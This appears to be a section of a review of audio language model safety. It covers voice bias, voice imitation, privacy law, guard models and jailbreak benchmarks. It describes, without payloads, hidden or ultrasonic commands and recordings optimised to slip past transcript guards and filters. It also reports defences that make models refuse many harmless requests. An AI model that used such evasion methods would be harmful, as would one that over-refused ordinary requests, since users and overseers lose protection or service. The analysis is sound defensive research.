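About 6% of the words in the transcripts were wrong, yet for three of the six models the transcripts changed the recommendation rate more than the audio did. Qwen2.5-Omni's recommendation rate varies so much that its advice would be unsafe in any format.

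The age of the voice mattered too. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B recommended surgery for 85.3% of cases spoken in young voices and 73.5% of those in old ones. When Tam and Chen told the models to work out a diagnosis first, the differences between male and female voices were no longer significant, but five of the six models still treated young and old voices differently. The older voices were also slower and harder to transcribe, so clarity may explain some of the difference.

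### Replying in someone else's voice

A cascade's synthesiser normally has a fixed voice and never receives the user's speech, so it cannot copy the user's voice. An end-to-end model that generates audio predicts the next piece of sound from the conversation so far, including the user's voice, so it may continue in that voice, just as a text model may continue in the style of its prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally replied in a voice resembling the user's. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices and adding a classifier that checks whether the output departs from them. These measures protect against both accidental imitation and requests for someone else's voice, as long as the classifier detects the change.

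Some end-to-end models avoid imitating the speaker's voice because of how they are designed. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested five models that answer speech with speech. Three open models, including GLM-4-Voice, send every answer through a component with one built-in voice. The two commercial models generate the speech themselves in a selectable voice. None of the five copied the speaker's voice in these tests.

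OpenAI's newer voice models also seem less prone to imitation. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried to get the models to impersonate people and clone voices without the system's external safeguards, and that the models complied with policy by default. The card gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried or how often they failed.

Controls on conversational models do little to stop someone who wants to impersonate a particular person, because dedicated voice-cloning software already exists. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used one such program, MegaTTS3, to make their 12 voices read questions the original speakers had never read. End-to-end models add the risk that a product people use for something else will imitate a person's voice.

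### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical or safety purposes. He et al. emphasise that the inference is illegal whether or not it leads to discrimination. The ban is awkward for a company that sells access to a general model, because it may not know whether a recording comes from a job interview or a video game. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects such companies to exclude banned uses in their contracts and to act when they learn of misuse. How responsibility is divided between the model's developer and the business using it remains unclear.

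The Princeton scenario may not fall under the ban, because the speaker was a law firm's client and the ban seems aimed mainly at protecting workers and students. The secretary scenario fits the ban better, and GPT-4o refused far more often in that scenario.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is the strictest relevant law in the United States. It requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a "voiceprint". People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. In 2023, the state's highest court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation, but a 2024 amendment allows a person only one recovery when a company repeatedly collects their data by the same method. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the act about recognising faces in photographs.

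According to He and colleagues, an ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but data extracted from it can be if that data makes identification possible. In 2022, a federal court in Illinois let a claim proceed that McDonald's had analysed the voices of drive-through customers. In 2024, a federal court in California let a claim against Meta proceed on the basis that its services could extract identifying features, even if Meta had not used them to identify anyone. Neither court decided the merits of the claim. Meta won another case that year, in which the court warned against placing "extraordinary burdens on businesses".

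No court ruling that He and colleagues cite settles how the law applies to an audio language model. A voiceprint could exist in the model's parameters, if training has linked a famous voice to a name, or in the vectors that the model computes whenever someone speaks. It is unclear whether either counts as a voiceprint, whether training counts as collecting one, or whether the ability to name a speaker proves that the model has stored one. If the law did apply to the parameters, a developer might be unable to comply, because current methods for removing information from a trained model often fail.

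Researchers can at least measure whether the vectors identify people. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes one method, which compares a model's audio vectors with those from a dedicated speaker-recognition system and varies how much speech an attacker needs to tell people apart. But a positive result would not set end-to-end models apart from cascades, because Krčo and colleagues found that Whisper's encoder, which many cascades contain, also distinguishes speakers. If the ability to identify someone is enough for the law to apply, it may cover some cascades too.

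In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court recognised in 1971 that a practice that treats everyone the same on paper can still be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a sufficient business reason. An employer who used a biased voice model to screen applicants could therefore be liable without intending to discriminate. The model's supplier could be liable too, because a federal court accepted in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) that a supplier of hiring software could count as the employer's agent. The same reasoning could apply to a cascade that rejects applicants because it mishears their accents.

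### The principle of least privilege

He et al. propose that developers follow the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need access to the microphone. If a voice assistant only has to carry out spoken commands, its language model needs the words but not the voice, so the developer should use a cascade.

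Other products need some of the sound. A language tutor has to assess pronunciation, but it doesn't need to identify the student. He et al. suggest altering the pitch and resonance of a voice before it reaches the backbone, or giving the backbone only the speech tokens that mainly carry linguistic content. They also suggest disguising the voices in training data so that a model never learns to connect them with names. They present these as ideas for future work, have not tested them on audio language models, and acknowledge that earlier systems for private transcription lost accuracy.

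The evidence since 2025 partly supports this proposal. In the tests by Bartelds and colleagues, the models received the caller's voice but made the decision that the words alone suggested in 119 of 120 runs. A cascade would probably have made the same decisions without exposing the voice to its backbone. But a cascade depends on its recogniser getting the words right, and in the freight negotiations that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the cascades got spoken amounts wrong far more often than GPT-Live did. For a company whose agent agrees prices, these errors may matter more than the risk of trait inference.

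He and colleagues consider the objection that developers could more simply train a model to refuse inappropriate requests. They reply that their own prompts easily got around GPT-4o's refusals. A stronger reply is that refusal training applies only to requests the model can recognise as inappropriate, but a model could give people with a certain accent worse advice in answer to an ordinary question. Withholding the accent can prevent this bias.

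Critics might also say that images carry similar risks, since a model can infer identity or location from a photograph. He and colleagues answer that sound is easier to filter, because transcription keeps the words and removes the voice, while a written description of an image loses much of what users need. They add that people can switch off a camera but cannot talk to an assistant without revealing their voice. The contrast is less sharp if developers can apply least privilege to images as well, and He and colleagues mention reports that faces were blurred in images before they reached an earlier OpenAI model.

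Some traits matter for safety, which makes the problem harder. The testers of OpenAI's GPT-Live tried voices that sounded like children's, presumably because a model should respond differently to a child. A cascade could not do so from the transcript unless the child's words revealed their age. Its developer could add a separate component that estimates whether the speaker is a child and passes on nothing else. This would fit the principle of least privilege, but the system would still be inferring a sensitive trait from a voice, and would sometimes get it wrong.

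## Defences with and without a transcript

Developers can add safety checks outside the main model, such as a component that estimates whether a speaker is a child. They can also check the incoming sound, the model's inputs and outputs, its internal vectors, and the actions an agent may take. Most of these checks work with either design. The main difference is that only a cascade produces a written record of exactly what its backbone receives.

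Any defence also has to withstand attackers who know about it. Removing one frequency band stopped most of the optimised recordings that Chen, Kim and colleagues tested, but an attacker who expects such a filter can design recordings that get past it. Testing a defence only against existing attacks can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

### Checking a transcript

In a cascade, the developer can pass the transcript to a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. The guard may misjudge a request, but it reads the same words as the backbone, including any transcription errors. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser that writes "transfer 100" when the speaker said "transfer 1000". The guard approves a transfer of 100 and the backbone makes it, so the user gets the wrong result, but the guard has checked the action the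 system took.

An end-to-end model doesn't need a transcript, so the developer has to make one just for the guard. If the transcript is wrong, the guard might approve a transfer of 100 while the model, working from the sound, transfers 1,000. OpenAI's developer reference *Realtime* says that a separate recogniser writes the transcript, which developers should treat as "a rough guide" to the model's interpretation. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes an insurance call in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident", but the voice model replied correctly about an auto accident. If the garbled word had been the one that made a request dangerous, a guard reading the transcript could have missed it while the model answered.

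An attacker can create such a mismatch on purpose. Some of the successful attack recordings in AUDIOJAILBREAK, for example, had transcripts that a moderation tool rated harmless.

The transcript may also arrive too late, because OpenAI's recogniser runs alongside the voice model and can finish after the reply has started. Developers can hold the reply until the transcript has been checked, but this adds a delay, which *VoiceSHIELD-Small* puts at 250 to 320 milliseconds for a small Whisper model followed by a text classifier. Otherwise, they can only cut off a reply that the user may already be hearing.

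One remedy is to have the voice model write the transcript itself, in a second request outside the conversation. In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary transcription if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation. This method reduces the mismatch but can't rule it out, because the model processes the sound again under different instructions. An attacker's recording might also affect the two runs differently.

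Checking the model's reply avoids part of the problem, because a harmful spoken answer has to contain harmful words no matter how the attack was delivered. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's, and blocked replies in certain high-severity categories. But an agent that secretly forwards private messages may say nothing that such a classifier would flag.

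Speech is also harder than text to check while a model is still producing it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks written replies one sentence at a time, and notes that harmful audio can lack clear sentence boundaries. According to OpenAI, the safeguards around GPT-Live check inputs and outputs during the conversation. They can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call. OpenAI does not say how often these checks miss harmful content or interrupt harmless conversations.

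Some outputs need a check on the sound itself. The classifier that stops GPT-4o from speaking in an unapproved voice runs while the model is generating audio. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% of the time in other languages. False alarms ended some conversations unnecessarily, particularly in languages other than English.

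### Separating voices before they reach the model

Liu and colleagues built CADV, a defence against hidden commands played over the user's voice. It assumes that the user and the command sound like different speakers, and it doesn't need a recording of the user's voice in advance.

CADV first uses a neural network to split the incoming sound into two tracks, the louder of which it treats as the user. It then computes a voice embedding for each track, a vector that represents how the speaker sounds. Finally, a recogniser transcribes the quieter track. CADV blocks the input only if

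$$r > \delta \;\wedge\; \cos(e_1,e_2) < \tau(r) \;\wedge\; W \text{ is meaningful}.$$

Here $r$ is the loudness of the second track relative to the first, $\delta$ is a threshold for silence, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two voice embeddings. The cosine measures how similar the voices are, and the threshold $\tau$ depends on $r$ because quiet speech gives less reliable embeddings. $W$ is the transcript of the second track, which has to be long enough and contain more than laughter or interjections.

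The highest detection rate for any kind of attack was 96%. Averaged over the ten kinds, the share of injected commands that agents followed fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. The share fell from 70.6% to 2.3% for commands at very high frequencies, but only from 72.4% to 29.0% for foreign speech. Ultrasonic commands still succeeded 34.0% of the time, so at least that share must have got past CADV. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that CADV detects ultrasonic commands especially well.

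CADV's main drawback is false alarms. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with background noise from each of six places. CADV blocked none of them with station noise, between 0.5% and 1.5% with noise from traffic, a bus or a park, 14% with cafeteria noise, and 35% with noise from a meeting room where several people were talking. The last step probably explains much of this, because it checks whether the second voice says something meaningful, not whether it gives the agent a command, so a colleague discussing the budget would meet the test.

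Suppose one request in a hundred is attacked in such a meeting, and CADV detects 96% of the attacks. It would correctly block 96 of every 10,000 requests and wrongly block 3,465. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real, so users would soon have reason to ignore them.

Liu and colleagues did not test CADV against attackers who replay or clone the user's voice, as someone who knew about CADV would probably try to do. CADV would probably also miss AudioHijack, whose sounds resemble room echo and add no words for the recogniser to transcribe.

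### Guard models for sound

A guard that receives the recording can use information that a transcript leaves out. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) measured the benefit by comparing transcript and audio versions of a moderation system on data from a video and live-streaming platform in more than 100 regions. Both versions received the same background information about each item. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a system finds more violations with fewer false alarms. Without retraining the backbone, audio improved the score by 0.041 on one set of content rules and by 0.003 on another. The gains were larger after full training on audio. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for these differences, and the 0.003 gain may be negligible.

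Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, built a guard for risks that depend on both the voice and the words, such as sexual content spoken in a child's voice. One part, SoundGuard, classifies the waveform. It covers children's voices, more than 6,000 public figures and sounds such as gunfire or screams. The other part transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the text to TextGuard, a small language model trained to recognise 15 kinds of harmful content. Simple rules combine the scores. For example, a developer can block a recording when

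$$s_{\text{child}} \ge \tau_1 \;\wedge\; c_{\text{sexual}} \ge \tau_2,$$

where $s$ comes from SoundGuard, $c$ comes from TextGuard, and the developer sets the thresholds. A voice-cloning service and a phone assistant can therefore apply different rules without retraining either part.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models prompted to act as guards. The table gives accuracy in percent, first averaged over seven test sets, then on the speech part of their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench.

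| Guard | Average | Speech: voice and content correct | Speech: content correct | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 87.1 | 83.2 | 93.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 93.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 67.2 | 28.9 | 84.6 | 2.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 49.9 | 23.5 | 52.3 | 1.0 |

AudioGuard's large lead over Gemini 3 on speech comes almost entirely from identifying the voice. To get full credit, a model had to name the celebrity whose voice it received, or say that the speaker was a child or unknown. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and a model with similar training would lose points here for refusing. The response times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include sending the recording over the internet, while AudioGuard ran on the researchers' own hardware.

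Some of the paper's reported figures contradict one another. On recordings made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard got both the voice and the content right 89.0% of the time, but SoundGuard got the voice right 79.0% of the time. The first figure cannot be higher than the second.

Other tests show that AudioGuard's performance depends on its transcripts and settings. Training TextGuard on text that had been converted to speech and transcribed back raised its accuracy on speech from 90.2% to 93.6%, because the training text then contained typical transcription errors. Overlapping background noise lowered the whole system's accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%. The average over the three parts of AudioSafetyBench was 86.6% with both thresholds at 0.5, but fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. TextGuard was also much weaker outside English, with an F1 score, which combines missed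 cases and false alarms, of 0.56 in Hindi compared with 0.86 in English.

AudioGuard correctly classified 95.3% of recordings in a set of adversarial audio, but those recordings were made to attack other models. Kang and colleagues describe no attack designed to get past AudioGuard. An attacker could optimise a recording against both parts of AudioGuard, and Whisper's parameters are public. AudioGuard also reintroduces a privacy risk that a cascade can avoid, because SoundGuard is partly meant to recognise people by their voices.

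### The price of stronger protection

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* compares two lightweight defences on the same ten open models. One is the guard from *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, a classifier built on Whisper that screens each recording before the model receives it. The other is a defensive prompt, a standing instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, then over-refusal, which is the share of 100 harmless requests that the system refused.

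| Input | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Typical jailbreak wording | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request surrounded by harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 edited versions | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Over-refusal | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The guard almost eliminated attacks with typical jailbreak wording but stopped fewer than half of the plain harmful requests that had worked before, so it may respond more to jailbreak wording than to the harm requested. It also did little against repeated attempts with different voices or edits, even though *VoiceSHIELD-Small* criticises transcript-based guards for discarding acoustic information. Most of the versions with different voices were also translations, so the guard's weakness there may partly be a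 weakness in other languages.

The defensive prompt was more effective overall, but models using it refused nearly half of the harmless requests. JALMBench similarly found that its best warning reduced accuracy on harmless spoken questions. A developer who looked only at attack success would choose the prompt, even though many users would find the resulting model unusable.

The guard took only 0.14 seconds to run. It cut the average time for requests that all the models refused from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request gets a fixed refusal and never reaches the model. For requests that they all answered, it raised the average from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. The defensive prompt seemed to cut the average for answered requests to 4.5 seconds, but that figure covers only two requests, compared with 23 without a defence. With the prompt, nearly every request was refused by at least one of the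 ten models.

Neither defence faced an attacker who knew about it. The 20 versions come closest because they represent an attacker who keeps trying, but the researchers chose them without regard to how the guard or the prompt responded. They say future tests should use attacks that adapt to the defence.

### From detecting harm to refusing

A jailbreak might succeed because the model fails to detect that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures in six end-to-end models, including Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and Voxtral Small.

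They collected harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers and harmless recordings that had drawn safe ones. At each layer of the model, they took the vector at the last position of the input and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart. They then measured each probe's AUROC on recordings held back from training. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful recording higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

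They also estimated how close each layer was to producing a refusal. With a version of the logit lens, which Billa used to look for transcripts, they added up the probabilities that a layer gives to tokens that typically begin a refusal, and averaged the total over the reply:

$$R_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} P_\ell(w \mid t).$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of refusal tokens. The probe separated the groups increasingly well in the middle and later layers, while $R_\ell$ stayed near zero throughout. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap and found a similar pattern in all six models.

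The low refusal score is unsurprising, because the recordings were selected from those the models answered. The probe is more informative, but it shows only that the vectors contain something that distinguishes harmful recordings from harmless ones. If the two groups also differed in voice, length or editing, the probe could have learned that difference instead of harmfulness. Even if it did detect harm, the models may not use that information the way the probe does.

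The defence, AEGIS, uses this signal. A small network called a gate reads a middle layer and gives each input a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, small trained components called adapters change the vectors in later layers:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell(A_\ell(h_\ell)).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are the adapter's trained matrices. AEGIS raises the strength $\alpha$ step by step until the model meets a preset criterion for refusing. The original model's parameters stay unchanged.

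AEGIS cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% across the six models and three sets of jailbreaks, after training on other examples from the same sets. When Liao and colleagues left the tested set out of training, the rate was 2.6%, which is the better guide to performance against unfamiliar attacks. On Voxtral Small, however, more than half of the unsafe answers remained on two of the three sets.

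Liao and colleagues measured over-refusal with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution. They call the average increase of 6.3 percentage points marginal, but over-refusal roughly doubled on Gemma 4, from 10.8% to 21.2%, and more than tripled on Voxtral Small, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The gate prevents a much larger increase. When they removed it and left the adapters permanently on, over-refusal on Qwen2-Audio rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3. This also suggests that the gate responds to more than how unfamiliar a recording is.

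They then compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. ALMGuard adds sound designed to trigger the model's existing refusals. SARSteer shifts the model's internal vectors towards refusal and, according to *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), also removes components associated with harmless speech to limit over-refusal. A third defence first transcribes the recording with Whisper. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on text jailbreaks read aloud (AJailBench), two kinds of attack from JALMBench and the conversations from SACRED-Bench. It then shows the change in over-refusal in percentage points.

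| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | |
| Whisper transcript | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| AEGIS, tested set left out | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

AEGIS did best on all three sets, though its developers ran the competing methods themselves and may not have found the best settings for each. SARSteer greatly increased over-refusal, which is surprising because it was designed to avoid that.

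Liao and colleagues describe Whisper transcription only as preprocessing, but if the transcript replaced the recording, their result compares a cascade with an end-to-end model that uses the same backbone. Transcription made almost no difference on one set, nearly doubled unsafe answers on another and almost eliminated them on the third, SACRED-Bench. The increase may have occurred because Qwen2-Audio handles text much better than speech, and so complied with requests it had failed to follow in the recordings. The drop on SACRED-Bench suggests that the conversation attack depends on more than its wording. The results come from only one old model, but they do not consistently favour either design.

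Liao and colleagues did not test attacks designed against AEGIS. Someone with the parameters could optimise a recording to keep the gate's score low while making a harmful answer likely, since the gate is differentiable, like the model. AEGIS also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add it. The paper does not report how much delay AEGIS adds.

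### Confirmation and permissions

When an agent can spend money or send messages, a developer can also limit what happens after an attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues recommend that when CADV may have mistaken a bystander for an attacker, the agent ask the user to confirm that they gave the command, rather than block the request. They did not test this, and they warn that it still makes the agent less convenient. At the false-alarm rate they measured in a meeting room, a user who made ten requests would answer three or four unnecessary questions.

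Some indirect evidence suggests that confirmation helps. AudioHijack's calendar attack worked less often on Voxtral Mini, mainly because that model tended to request confirmation before sending an email. But spoken confirmation creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can play a hidden command may also be able to play a hidden "yes". The attack on Gemini also showed that a user can approve a question they never heard. Requiring a tap or a fingerprint would prevent a purely acoustic attacker from answering, as long as the screen clearly showed what the user was approving. It would also make voice control much less convenient for drivers.

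Agents that keep a memory need protection beyond a single conversation, since a false entry can influence later actions. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* reports that defences for stored memories are still largely not designed for audio. They rely on records of where each item came from, which developers have not yet standardised. For audio, such a record would need to show who was speaking and which microphone or file the sound came from.

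Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't depend on detecting the attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live's voice models launched unable to run code and without broad access to tools of their own, which limits the cybersecurity risk they pose. The company says it will reassess the safeguards before giving the models more tools. But the voice models can hand work to more capable models, so the limits also have to cover what those models may do with a request that began as audio.

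## What spoken safety tests measure

In most tests of spoken jailbreaks, researchers play harmful requests to a model, count the refusals or the harmful answers, and report a percentage. The percentage alone doesn't show how well safety training works on speech, because a model that mishears requests can score as well as one that refuses them. A gap between two systems is also not enough to show that one design is safer, since the gap may come from the language models inside them.

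### Requests that the model did not understand

Suppose researchers play 100 harmful requests to a model. It mishears 40 of them and says something irrelevant. It understands the other 60 and gives unsafe answers to 12. If $c$ is the share of requests it understands and $A_c$ is the share of those that get an unsafe answer, the attack success rate over all requests is

$$A = c\,A_c = 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.12.$$

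If the same model gives unsafe answers to 15 of the 100 requests in text, it looks safer in speech than in text by the first measure (12% against 15%) and less safe by the second (20% against 15%).

The 12% rate estimates how often a harmful spoken request gets a harmful answer today, while the 20% rate estimates how often the model's refusals fail once it has understood the request. The 20% rate matters for the future because, if the developer raised understanding to 95% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise to 19%.

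The unsafe-answer rates of 20% for speech and 15% for text are still not quite comparable, because the text rate covers all 100 typed requests and the speech rate covers only the 60 spoken requests the model understood. If 12 of the 15 unsafe typed answers were to those same 60 requests, the typed rate on them would also be 20%, and speech would have made no difference. Researchers therefore need to compare text and speech on the same set of understood requests.

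Aloufi and colleagues built the distinction between the two rates into an evaluation framework in March 2026. They took 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, and had one synthetic voice read them to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. A language model first judged whether each answer showed understanding of the prompt, then sorted the answers into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with a warning, and plainly harmful answers. The last two groups count as successful attacks.

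Of the prompts each model understood, Phi-4 refused 50.0%, answered 39.6% harmlessly and answered 9.9% unsafely, while Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2%, answered 41.9% harmlessly and answered 11.4% unsafely. Most of the answers they gave were harmless, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

Correcting for understanding made little difference in this experiment. The percentages in each category imply that the judge counted about 96% of Phi-4's answers and 91% of Qwen2-Audio's as showing understanding. Over all 1,400 prompts, Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate would be about 10.4% instead of 11.4%. But the check may be too lenient, because the judge works from the answer alone and its instructions allow a refusal to count as understanding. A stock apology could therefore pass even if the model caught only one alarming word of the request.

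The framework also measures cross-modal safety inconsistency, the relative loss of safety when the same prompts are given as audio instead of text. It was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. The size of the absolute change depends on which rate these figures describe. The 31% would mean a rise from about 8.7% to 11.4% if it referred to unsafe answers, but a fall from about 67% to 46% if it referred to refusals.

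### Harmless requests as a control

Adding harmless requests makes it easier to tell whether a model refuses a request because it is harmful or because the model failed to understand it. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on 100 harmful spoken requests and 100 similar but harmless ones, in five European languages and in mixtures of two languages. The table gives average refusal rates for six of the models, in percent, followed by a score out of 100 for how accurately each transcribed speech in the five languages.

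| Model | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Transcription score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4 | 21.5 | 97.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 89.1 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.0 | 19.0 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 10.8 | 87.3 |
| SALMONN | 78.1 | 65.0 | 3.8 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.9 | 7.2 | 63.2 |

SALMONN refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals are weak evidence that it recognised harm. A test using only harmful requests would miss this and make SALMONN look much safer than Voxtral Small. It is also unclear how much SALMONN understood. Its transcripts were almost entirely wrong, but it named the topic of a spoken sentence correctly 54% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven topics. It may have picked up the subject of a request without the details, or it may be bad at following instructions to transcribe.

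Ceccatelli and colleagues also count an empty reply as a refusal. This could make a model like Gemma 3n, which gave no answer to 91% of spoken maths problems, seem safer than it is.

When requests mixed two languages other than English, the models gave helpful answers to 55.7% of harmless requests, compared with 70.9% for requests in a single language. Harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Confusion does not explain all of these results, because models that merely understood less should have given fewer harmful answers too. SALMONN was an exception, as its rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7%, which one would expect if it understood fewer of the requests.

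Testing harmless requests also revealed a drawback of one defence, in which Ceccatelli and colleagues instructed the models to restate each request in English and confirm its intent before answering. GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests rose from 86.6% to 88.2%, which would have looked like a small improvement if only harmful requests had been tested. But its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 89.3%.

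If researchers count refusals rather than harmful answers, mishearing can make a model look less safe. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) asked voice agents to carry out harmful tasks with software tools. Kimi-Audio refused 51.8% of the requests in English but 2.7% in six Indian languages. On ordinary tool requests, it filled in the details correctly 57.6% of the time in English and 28.2% in those languages. It probably failed to refuse some harmful requests because it had not understood them, in which case it may not have been able to carry them out either.

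### What clean synthetic speech leaves out

Many spoken tests use a speech synthesiser to read out a written list of harmful prompts. Aloufi and colleagues reasonably justify this by noting that existing collections of real speech do not combine clear recordings, labels for harmful content and a balanced range of speakers, and do not separate the effects of accent, emotion and recording quality. A single synthetic voice removes those differences, so any variation in refusals comes from the words.

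If a safety test uses only one voice, its result applies only to that voice. When Aloufi and colleagues synthesised prompts in 48 combinations of speaker, accent and emotion, the severity of the answers to identical harmful prompts varied with the accent. The gap was widest between African accents and English or American ones for Phi-4, and between Indian accents and American or Australian ones for Qwen2-Audio. When the prompts were harmless, both models kept a neutral, professional tone with every accent, so a test of ordinary questions would have missed some of the differences.

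How and where a prompt is spoken may affect the results of a safety test more than whether the voice is human or synthetic. In JALMBench, human and synthetic voices produced similar results, but the human speakers were reading plain requests aloud, whereas people at home hesitate, correct themselves and talk over a television.

*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark from Stanford University and two partners, shows how much noise can affect speech recognition. It covers 14 end-to-end models and three cascades. On audiobook recordings with added noise, the cascades got about 5% of the words wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%, while the December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio got 45% wrong. Some of those errors may be replies that were not transcripts. Still, if researchers played harmful requests to GPT-4o Audio in the same noise, they could easily mistake failures to understand for safe behaviour. *AHELM*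 tests noise and safety separately, so its safety scores do not cover this case.

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen et al., 2025) covers more of what happens in real use. It has more than 4,420 recordings and 26 tasks, and tests 14 models on background noise, overlapping speakers, emotional voices and cloned voices, among other things. Closed models generally coped better than open ones with noise and overlapping speech, but highly emotional speech still affected their safety. Much of the material is synthetic, although the paper describes the recordings as coming from real-world scenarios. For the 840 recordings in the fairness tests, for example, GPT-4o wrote the scripts and a synthesiser read them.

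Failures are harder to explain when test recordings vary in realistic ways. Wang and colleagues, who built VoxSafeBench, point out that *AudioTrust* does not keep the words fixed while changing one property of the sound. If a model complies with a desperate caller's request, the cause may be the caller's story rather than the voice.

VoxSafeBench isolates the effect of sound by using requests that are harmless as text. In one, someone asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, first in an adult's voice and then in a child's. To find out why a model fails, Wang and colleagues checked whether strong text models responded properly when the transcript stated that the speaker was a child, and whether the audio model could tell a child from an adult when asked directly. They also repeated their main tests with human recordings. The leading models usually identified the speaker or the scene when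 asked, and responded well to the written version. But they often ignored the same fact when only the sound conveyed it, despite a standing instruction reminding them that the voice and background might matter.

A cascade would fail most of these tests because of its design, which is a limitation for a product that children use. Those failures do not show that a cascade is easier to jailbreak, so a benchmark that averaged these tests with jailbreak tests into one safety score would mislead anyone comparing the designs.

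### Different backbones

In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain and colleagues tested three end-to-end models with about 7 billion parameters each and three cascades with larger language models, so differences between the two groups may reflect the language models rather than the designs. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each system refused.

| System | English | Six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
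| Kimi-Audio, end-to-end | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, end-to-end | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, end-to-end | 7.5 | 15.3 |
| Whisper with Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 56.0 | 46.5 |
| Whisper with Gemma 3, 27 billion | 59.6 | 38.2 |
| Whisper with Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 39.0 | 47.1 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that end-to-end models lag behind cascades on safety. But the three cascades share a recogniser and differ only in their backbones, and their English refusal rates still vary by up to 21 points. Kimi-Audio refused more often than the cascade with the largest backbone. It was within about four points of the cascade closest to it in size, a difference that could easily be chance with 256 recordings. The gap in Indian languages is too large to be chance, but it combines the effects of design, backbone and poor understanding.

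Refusal rates also depended on an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which accompanied every harmful task. When Jain and colleagues removed it in a smaller test, the cascades with Gemma and Llama refused only about a quarter as often, while the refusal rates of Kimi-Audio and the cascade with Qwen3 fell moderately. The ranking of cascaded and end-to-end designs could therefore change with the developer's standing instructions.

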